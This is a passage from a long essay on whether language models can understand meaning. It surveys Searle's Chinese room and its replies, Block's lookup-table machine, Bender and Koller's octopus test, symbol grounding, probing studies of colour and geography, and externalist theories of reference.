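Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it contained a "script", a stored outline of what people know about restaurants. Some researchers believed such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

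Searle then imagined doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back his answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle argued that a computer following the program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

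The man follows the same program as the computer, step by step, without understanding Chinese, and someone could follow any other program with as little understanding. The argument therefore goes further than the point that two machines can give the same answers by different methods.

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion:

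1. Computer programs are formal. They say what to do with symbols of a given shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form alone does not suffice for content (in Searle's terms, syntax does not suffice for semantics).
4. Therefore, running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The room supports the third premise, since the man has all of the form and none of the content.

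Searle claimed only that a machine can't get the causal powers needed for a mind merely by running a program. He accepted that some computers can think, because he held that a brain is also a computer under some description, and brains think. He left open whether only living tissue can think, a question he called "up for grabs". He added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and inferred that any machine with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Similarly, an electric motor must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast, but it needn't burn petrol.

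### Why more scale would not help

If the argument is sound, no amount of scale will produce understanding. More parameters make the rulebook longer, more text makes its answers better, and more compute gets the man through more steps, but the result is still a program. Searle wrote that a computer's understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his own grasp of German, so on his view a bigger model is no closer to understanding than a small one.

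Searle rejects only one of the five assumptions behind the scaling hypothesis, the one about organisation, at least as it applies to programs. He could accept that loss may keep falling and that broad data may keep producing broad ability. He could also accept that a network may contain a world model, though he would regard the model as more symbols. He leaves open whether silicon could support a mind by some other means.

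No benchmark result could refute Searle's argument, because Searle already assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers. On his view, a model could write a correct proof about fluids without knowing what a fluid is. The argument therefore can't be used to predict what larger models will be able to do.

### The man and the system

Many researchers gave what Searle called the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scraps of paper and the pencils, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

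This inference fails because something inside a man can have a property that he lacks. The bacteria in his gut may divide every half hour, though he doesn't. Likewise, the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man who runs it does not. Searle found this absurd. He wrote that the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese part knows more than that is the point in dispute. Anyone who asked in Chinese what a hamburger is would get a good answer, and if the man then said in English that he hadn't understood the question, that denial would come from the part that understands English.

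Searle fairly objected that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking part is that a program gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticises both sides for arguing about who or what in the room understands without defining understanding. Without a definition, defenders of the systems reply can't say where the understanding is or how to measure it, and Searle can always object that it isn't "real" understanding.

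Searle also objected that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. A stomach turns inputs into outputs, and under some description it runs a program, so by the same reasoning it should understand things too. A functionalist can answer that understanding requires a particular organisation, which stomachs don't have. The systems reply requires only that the right program understands, not that every program does.

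### The luminous room

*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) argues that the room misleads people because of its size and speed, and offers a parallel case. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone don't suffice for luminance. To prove it, the sceptic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, and the room stays dark.

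The argument has the same form as Searle's, and its conclusion is false. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for us to see by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the sceptic waves it once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, and human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The room looks dark because of the limits of arms and eyes, so its darkness is not evidence about the nature of light.

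The Chinese room is slow on a similar scale. If the rulebook is GPT-3, the man has to do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce one token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the first token would take him 11,000 years. A data centre does the same work in a fraction of a second. If he memorised the rules, as Searle suggests, he would also have to learn 175 billion numbers. People have no reliable intuitions about what would be going on inside such a man.

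Searle replied that the analogy fails because light is explained causally, by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, whereas formal symbols, as such, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. He regarded the third premise as a logical truth that no later discovery could overturn.

Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They thought that AI based on handwritten rules was failing for practical reasons, such as its slowness at recognising objects, and they expected more from machines built like brains. They objected that Searle could not know his third premise to be true. It already contains most of his conclusion, and intelligent people have often been unable to imagine things that turned out to be true. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, found it unintelligible that sound could be waves in the air.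 The luminous room shows that failing to see how symbol handling could produce understanding is poor evidence that it can't, though it doesn't show that it can.

### Water pipes and a gym full of men

Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if the program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room operates a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He compared the simulation to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet, and argued that it copies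 the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

Some simulations, however, do what they simulate, as when a simulated calculator on a phone adds numbers. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. The example of the pipes doesn't help settle this, because people's reactions to it depend on which view they already hold.

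Even if the brain simulator does understand, this would only show that a program with the organisation of a human brain can understand. GPT-3 does not copy a brain and was not designed to. To extend the conclusion to language models, supporters of scaling would have to show that training on text produces an organisation similar enough to the brain's for understanding.

By 1990 neural networks had become popular again, and Searle adapted the room to them. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one node or connection in a network. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it knows a word of the language. He also argued more generally that one man working alone can do any calculation that many men can do side by side, so if calculation doesn't give understanding to the man in the room, it doesn't give it to the gym.

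Churchland and Churchland pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also calculated that a fair simulation in the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 earths, because a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. They thought that if someone did assemble such a simulation, faithfully copying the brain's connections, the natural assumption would be that it could think.

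They also claimed that Searle's argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because networks transform patterns of activity rather than follow rules for handling symbols. Searle's position is stronger here. GPT-3 runs on ordinary digital chips, and every step is arithmetic that a person could do with a pencil. So if the argument refutes strong AI for handwritten programs, it also refutes it for trained networks.

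According to Searle, the Churchlands held that a big enough Chinese gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, which is close to the strong scaling hypothesis about networks. He accepted that this was possible but said it would have nothing to do with computation.

### A running program is a causal process

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers identified a gap between the premises and the conclusion of Searle's argument. The first premise is about the program, a formal object like a recipe, but strong AI is a claim about the computer running it, a physical thing in which some states cause others. The same reasoning would imply that following a recipe can't produce a cake, because recipes are formal, cakes are crumbly and form does not suffice for crumbliness.

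Searle had anticipated part of this. He granted that real computers have physical effects, such as the heat and hum of his own, and he saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too. But any such effect would come from the hardware, which strong AI holds is irrelevant. He therefore argued that his opponents could talk either about abstract symbols, which cause nothing, or about the physics of a particular machine, which they had said didn't matter.

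Chalmers's point supplies a third option. When the drinks machine described earlier already holds one coin, it is in a state that causes the next coin to release a drink. This is a physical fact about the machine, but it would be equally true of a machine with brass levers or one with a chip. Functionalists think that understanding depends on such facts about which states cause which others. Searle's premises don't address whether these facts suffice for content, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

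Searle had another argument that meaning can't come from the program. Suppose, he wrote, that the man gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The program runs as before, so, he concluded, nothing in it can make the symbols be about hamburgers. This conclusion is hasty, because in the rules for Chinese the character for "eat" connects in certain ways with those for food, hunger and restaurants, and it would take an extraordinary codebook to turn every possible conversation into a sensible game of chess. Still, a pattern of connections may narrow down what the symbols mean without settling it. How words come to refer to particular things is a separate problem, and it arises equally for a pattern of firing neurons considered apart from the body and the world.

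The Chinese room therefore fails as a proof, but it shows how strange functionalism is. A functionalist has to accept that pipes or paper could understand a story if they had the right organisation. Nobody has shown that they could, so it remains an assumption that the right organisation is enough for understanding. Searle's alternative is at least as incomplete, because he never said which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland noted that one of those powers is to smell bad when rotting, which an artificial mind presumably would not need.

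### A machine that stores every answer

Functionalists have a separate reason to doubt that good answers show intelligence. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass any conversational test of a fixed length, say an hour, but has no intelligence. A large and clever team lists every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour, then keeps the strings in which the second person's replies are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent character, the team might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person types again, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

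The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever anyone types, but only by finding its place in a list, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it with a man who does well against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are no evidence that he can play. Block wrote that if the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no clever team behind it, it would be just as unintelligent, because the processing inside it would be just as simple.

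Block accepted that a machine could think without working like a person. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. But he concluded that some ways of producing sensible answers do not count as intelligence, so behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent.

The table and the room therefore threaten different views. The table is a counterexample to behaviourism, and a functionalist can accept the example because a list is organised nothing like a mind. Searle's argument is supposed to hold even for a system that is organised like one. Block had his own doubts about functionalism but did not go that far. He held that some systems run by little men shuffling symbols would be intelligent, and that the unintelligent ones are those whose states don't cause one another in the way ours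 do.

### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's table for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different sequences of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 100 trillion entries.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. GPT-3's perplexity of 5.6 suggests that about 5.6²⁰, or 10¹⁵, typical passages of 20 tokens would remain. This is an underestimate, because the first few tokens of a passage are harder to predict than later ones.

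| Length of passage | All sequences of tokens | Typical English passages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10⁹⁴ | about 10¹⁵ |
| 110 tokens | 10⁵¹⁷ | more than 10⁸⁰ |
| 2,000 tokens | 10⁹⁴⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

A table of sensible sentences is conceivable, but a table of sensible paragraphs would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block similarly guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The size of the table didn't affect his argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which has to hold for every possible machine, including those nobody could build.

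Even the typical passages of 20 tokens outnumber GPT-3's parameters by more than 5,000 to one, and the model's training text can have contained at most one in 3,000 of them. A model's capacity for memorising text can also be measured. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicted the total that models would memorise from sequences of various lengths, with an average error of 1.7%. A network that predicts unfamiliar paragraphs well must therefore be doing something other than looking them up.

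Branwen's point about sums also applies to Searle's rulebook. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that the book has to contain a method of addition, because a questioner could ask in Chinese for the sum of any numbers.

A language model could still be partly a lookup table. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to learn. They recommend treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which researchers must rule out before they credit a model with anything more. A high test score is weak evidence against it if the questions were in the training text. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can repeat long stretches of their training text but can also blend patterns from it into something new.

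Block noted that a smaller machine could also combine stored answers with tricks. His example was the psychiatrist program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It looked for words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suspected that a modest stock of conversations and some tricks like these might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored and stop listening. So the impossibility of the full table rules out pure lookup but not a mixture of stored answers and tricks.

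### Could the table think after all?

A few philosophers argue that a lookup table can be intelligent. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines a person whose brain is replaced by a computer running an enormous set of Excel spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible signal from the senses with a signal to the muscles and the number of the spreadsheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as before. Pelczar argues that it still has beliefs, desires and intelligence, because these depend only on how a brain's outputs vary with its inputs.

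If he is right, there is almost no gap between useful performance and understanding, and a large enough network would need only the right responses to understand. One of his arguments is that natural selection favours a brain for the behaviour it produces, and the internal wiring matters only because it affects that behaviour. Since selection also favours brains for their intelligence, he infers that intelligence consists in patterns of response.

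This inference fails because selecting something for its effects doesn't make it identical to those effects. For the same reason, we can't tell how a network works inside from a low loss alone. Pelczar admits that his opponents could identify intelligence with the wiring that produces the responses, but he thinks they have given no good reason to.

One argument that a lookup table does not think is that it is static, with every response stored in advance. Pelczar answers by imagining a demon who writes down all the possible states of a man's brain before the man is born, then moves the brain from each state to the next by consulting the notes. Pelczar says the man would think exactly as he does now. A critic can reply that the demon is doing the man's thinking, much as Block's programmers did the thinking for their machine.

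Pelczar accepts that a table of this size would need more resources than the universe contains. He is more interested in networks that respond as a brain does but are wired differently. He doesn't think anyone can yet tell whether existing language models are thinking agents.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The programmers in Searle's story know Chinese and write the rules, which gave him an easy explanation of why the answers seem meaningful. Whatever meaning they have, he wrote, is "solely in the minds" of the people who program the computer and the people who use it. But nobody wrote GPT-3's rules; its engineers supplied a training algorithm and a large body of text. Most of them could not have answered many of the questions that GPT-3 can.

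Training makes no difference to the logic of Searle's argument, because a trained network is still a program, and so is the algorithm that trains it. The man in the room could carry out the training by hand as well. At one operation a second, it would take him about 10¹⁶ years to produce the network's 175 billion numbers, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Whether the rulebook was written by hand or learned in training affects what one should expect to find in it. Anyone could read Schank's restaurant script and see how little it contained. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, gives a similar example, a program that responds to "red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can make only 27 pictures, all from parts that its programmer supplied, and nobody would say that it understands the phrase. A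 trained network has no such list of parts, and neither its users nor its makers can tell by reading the parameters what it has learned.

Havlík also treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle, who had thought that brains recognise faces without doing any computation. Networks that run as ordinary programs now recognise faces too. This counts against some of Searle's guesses about biology, but it doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, in which Searle already grants that the program can perform as well as one likes.

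Block allowed that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine and not to them, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. A language model is harder to classify because it learned by itself, but from billions of sentences written by people who understood them. When it makes a good joke, it may be repeating somebody's joke, as Block's machine does, or it may have learned how jokes work.

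Some recent writers apply the Chinese room to language models but change the argument. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) takes the room to show that a model's knowledge lacks grounding because it comes from outside rather than from the model's own experience. This suggests that giving the model experience would provide the grounding, but Searle rejected this remedy. He argued that if the room were inside a robot and some of the symbols came from a camera, the man would just have more symbols to sort.

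*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they come from something with the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these. It accepts that people can still gain knowledge from the outputs, as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer that means nothing by its reading. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A functionalist would say that whether a model has intentions depends on its internal organisation, which someone would have to examine.

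In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether language models work by looking things up or by using representations, which are internal stand-ins for things. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the feature, so that knowing the state makes the feature less surprising. The system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances change a little. Finally, the state must be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who finds their way with it, but not for someone who can only use it to mop up milk.

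These conditions don't depend on who wrote the rules or what the system is made of, and researchers can test them by altering a state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Yetman argues that language models meet them in at least some cases, where lookup can't explain their behaviour. He leaves open whether the features the models represent belong to the world or only to text, and whether having such representations amounts to understanding.

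## The octopus test: learning meaning from text alone

Searle argued that a program could give perfect answers and still understand nothing. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means and that its answers would eventually show this, which makes their claim easier to test than Searle's. If they are right, networks trained only on text can't have the kind of world models that the scaling hypothesis needs, because text doesn't contain enough information to connect words with things.

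### Two islanders and an octopus

The octopus test is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply to A's messages. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

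Small talk is easy for the octopus because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't build the catapult and try it. It notices only that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because the task requires knowing which things the words stand for.

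"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, such as getting somebody to open a window, and it always concerns something outside language. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding e means working out i. The listener has to infer part of the intent, because the conventional meaning of the words is the same in every context while the intent varies. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

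Bender and Koller argue from these definitions that a learner trained only on text can't work out the intents behind it, because the text contains only the expressions. Adding more text doesn't help, since it supplies only more expressions. But they also call text a "projection" of people's intents, and a projection carries some information about its source, as a shadow does about a hand. Their argument therefore depends on how much a learner can recover from the projection, which the definitions don't settle.

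### Harnad's dictionary

The octopus test derives from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He took it from Searle, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out two differences. Harnad's argument applied only to programs that handle symbols by rules, while Searle's also covered neural networks. And unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem had a solution.

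As Havlík describes Harnad's solution, the senses produce an image-like copy of a thing, and a network reduces the copy to the features that distinguish one category from another. These categories ground a basic set of names, which can then be used to define others. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and asks how few of them a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions. Knowing those words stops the regress in which each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. On this view, the octopus is missing much less than it seems, because it has an enormous dictionary and lacks only the starter vocabulary.

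### The bear, then and now

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear scenario in December 2019. They gave it the start of a scene in which a man called Robinson has only some sticks and a survivalist begins to advise him. One continuation told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another told him to place the sticks over his head. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and one completion turned into a conversation. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. Within six months of these tests, GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit sum it was tested on.

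Current chatbots handle both prompts easily. They give the usual safety advice about the bear, which is not to run, to back away while looking as large as possible, and to use the sticks if it attacks. They can also help with the catapult. But the comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while chatbots are trained on text that includes survival guides, and laboratories train them further after pretraining. Their advice about the bear could also be copied from a web page.

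In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose rules go against the habits of real ones, and asked models to write in them without seeing any examples. They tested GPT-4o and three open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 answers to each rule. Most models at least partly followed most of the rules, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A system that knew only which words usually occur together would have drifted back towards ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues infer that the models can sometimes act on the meaning of an instruction, but don't claim that this is human understanding.

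Bender and Koller could accept results like these without giving up their thesis. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If such programs became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but one could conclude instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could likewise say that answering questions about bears and catapults doesn't require understanding. But with each such concession the argument predicts less about behaviour, and what remains is close to Searle's argument.

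### What a learner can work out from assertions

Bender and Koller gave a second example, in which a model reads all the Java code on a public website and then has to run a program. They argued that it can't, because the code doesn't show what programs do. Critics replied that programmers also write tests, which are lines asserting that a piece of code gives a certain result. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions.

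Their learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is more than real text offers, since the learner chooses the queries and the oracle is never wrong. To succeed, the learner must turn expressions into representations that let a second program, without the oracle, determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

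The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Sums have this property. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and records the position of the first that does. If that string is "8", the learner records the same position for "3+5", so the second program can determine that the two sums are equal.

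The learner must fail on some languages in which values depend on context. One example is a family of programs that print whether a number n is less than a hidden number K, which may be infinite. Suppose K is infinite and the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000. The oracle confirms each time that n is less than K. It would give the same answers if K were 1,001, so the learner forms the same representations in both cases. But the correct answers differ at n = 1,001, so the learner must get one of them wrong. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises at a larger number.

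The theorem is less damaging to language models than it sounds. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect a similar result to hold there, and their standard requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If the numbers stop at a million, the learner can find K with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. A person who could run the programs but never saw K would also see only a finite number of results, so contact with the world doesn't solve this problem either.

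Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, drop the demand for perfection and measure how uncertain a reader remains about what a speaker meant. If M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty of a listener who also knows the context, and the second is how much uncertainty the context removes. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns. If "have chewing gum?" could equally well be about "you" or "her", and anyone in the room would know which, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

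Cheng and Cotterell use this to derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words. For some 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which drop the pronoun, the limit is about 93%. The simple rule of using the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise assuming "I", is right 85% of the time. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better. But the test presents each line without the ones before it. Language models usually have the earlier conversation, and a person given only one line would also have difficulty. The result limits how much meaning can be recovered from one utterance, but it is much weaker evidence about what a learner can get from a large body of text.

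### Meaning as a concept's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's definition of meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings, although nobody can point to either. Even "postage stamp" gets its meaning mostly from its links to the concepts of paying, letters and delivery, not from the objects it refers to. A stamp could be larger than a house, or a scent that intelligent ants leave on their parcels, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

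Philosophers call this conceptual role theory, which amounts to functionalism about concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as a part of a concept's role that some concepts lack. On this view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut. It doesn't know what one looks like, but it may know that people eat them and that A's machine throws them. Similarly, people who had never heard of H₂O had an incomplete concept of water, but the word still meant something to them.

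Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal these roles because the roles in people's minds shaped it, which is close to Sutskever's argument about the reality behind a text. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. They conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its training data and have to look at how its internal states relate to each other.

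### Colours, directions and maps

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the internal vectors for colour words from networks trained only on text. They compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which colours that look alike to people are close together. The two arrangements matched partly but significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones, although the networks had never processed a picture.

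Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then asked whether a few examples could connect such an arrangement to something outside ordinary prose. They drew small grids out of text characters, showed a model what "left" looked like, and tested whether it could use "right". They represented colours with numerical codes. Versions of GPT-2 struggled, but the much larger GPT-3 often succeeded, even with some words that the examples hadn't covered. This is the most direct evidence that scale makes grounding easier, because the larger model needed only a few examples to work out many of the other words.

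In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether the Llama 2 models encode the locations of places. They fed the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained a simple linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in location among places left out of its training. It did much worse on places within New York City. Probes for the dates of historical figures also worked well, and larger models gave better results than smaller ones.

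A probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model might not use it. The researchers also trained the probe on thousands of true coordinates, so they supplied the map's orientation and scale. Researchers have since tested more directly whether networks use what they represent by altering those representations, for instance in a network that learned a board game.

Cheng and Cotterell's recent work on colour shows a further limit. Text can teach how colours are arranged, but a description doesn't determine the exact shade a speaker is looking at. They used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips and a listener has to pick it. Using the description alone, no method could get moderately close to the right colour more than about 70% of the time, and the models they tested did worse. "Darkish red" fits many reds, and the listener picks the right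 one by looking at the chips.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some philosophers use matches like these to answer Bender and Koller. One is Anders Søgaard. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he thinks reference itself is probably learnable from raw text because the statistics of words are stable across languages and senses.

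The usual objection, like Searle's about the chess moves, is that one pattern can fit many things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same rule as the word "and". Similarly, a map learned from text would fit a mirror image of the Earth just as well. A few fixed points would remove most of this ambiguity, but they have to come from outside the pattern. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts this when it suggests that word patterns ground a model's outputs if they are also "caused in the right way".

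### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think a word's history can connect it to what it refers to. They describe ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, without saying anything. When a student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, he says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. Everything Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. The connection runs through the people Luke got the name from, back to Peano.

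This view, called externalism, comes from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can.

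A language model's training text consists of words with this kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether the model's own words refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers, not on whether it has experienced the things they name. They see no decisive argument for or against its belonging to one. Their conclusion is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. The octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't pick one out of a row of objects, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches.

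Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models don't solve the grounding problem but "circumvent" it, by using content that people have already grounded. They also think this makes false answers intrinsic to the design, because the model has no independent access to the world. Their argument seems right for a model that has only text, but less so for one that can search, measure or run a program.

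### States that training ties to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, looks to training for the link between a network's internal states and the world. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but indicating age isn't their job. A fuel gauge does have the job of indicating how much petrol is left, because someone put it in the car to do that. On the theory the paper adopts, an internal state of a network is about something if it carries information about that thing and learning kept the state because it carries that information.

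Training on human feedback can meet this condition. If raters reward correct answers about capital cities, training strengthens the states that track which city is the capital, and it does so because of a fact about the world. Mollo and Millière think a model can get reference this way without a body or senses. But raters reward answers they believe, so training may instead select for states that track the raters' opinions. When the raters are well informed, these states are hard to distinguish from states that track the facts.

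### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that neither structure nor history gives words a meaning unless the speaker has the right intentions. Suppose Sita thinks a small animal is stuck in her window and says it's a bat. It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. A word's history doesn't remove the need for intentions either, because borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor.

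These intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, causes her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have anything similar, partly because a model stores "bat" as a single vector for both meanings. But that is true only of the first step. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how each later layer of a Transformer reads the current state, does a calculation and adds the result. These calculations draw on the surrounding words, so "bat" next to "cave" soon has a different vector from "bat" next to "wicket". If one of these vectors represents the animal and causes the output, it looks a lot like an implicit intention. Whether it does represent the animal is again a question about the model's internal states.

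Mandelkern and Linzen reply that speakers need at most a slight intention, perhaps only to go along with the community's usage, and that nobody has shown that models can't have it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies mean something although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, because they preserve a text that somebody meant, but object that a model writes sentences nobody has written before.

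They also imagine a community whose writing looks exactly like English but means something very different. Training on that writing would produce the same network, so they conclude that the network isn't sensitive to meaning. But people are also insensitive to this kind of switch. Speakers on Twin Earth could be in the same mental state as we are when they ask for water, and their word would still mean XYZ rather than H2O. If this doesn't make human words meaningless, it can't make a model's words meaningless either.

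### Images, tools and feedback

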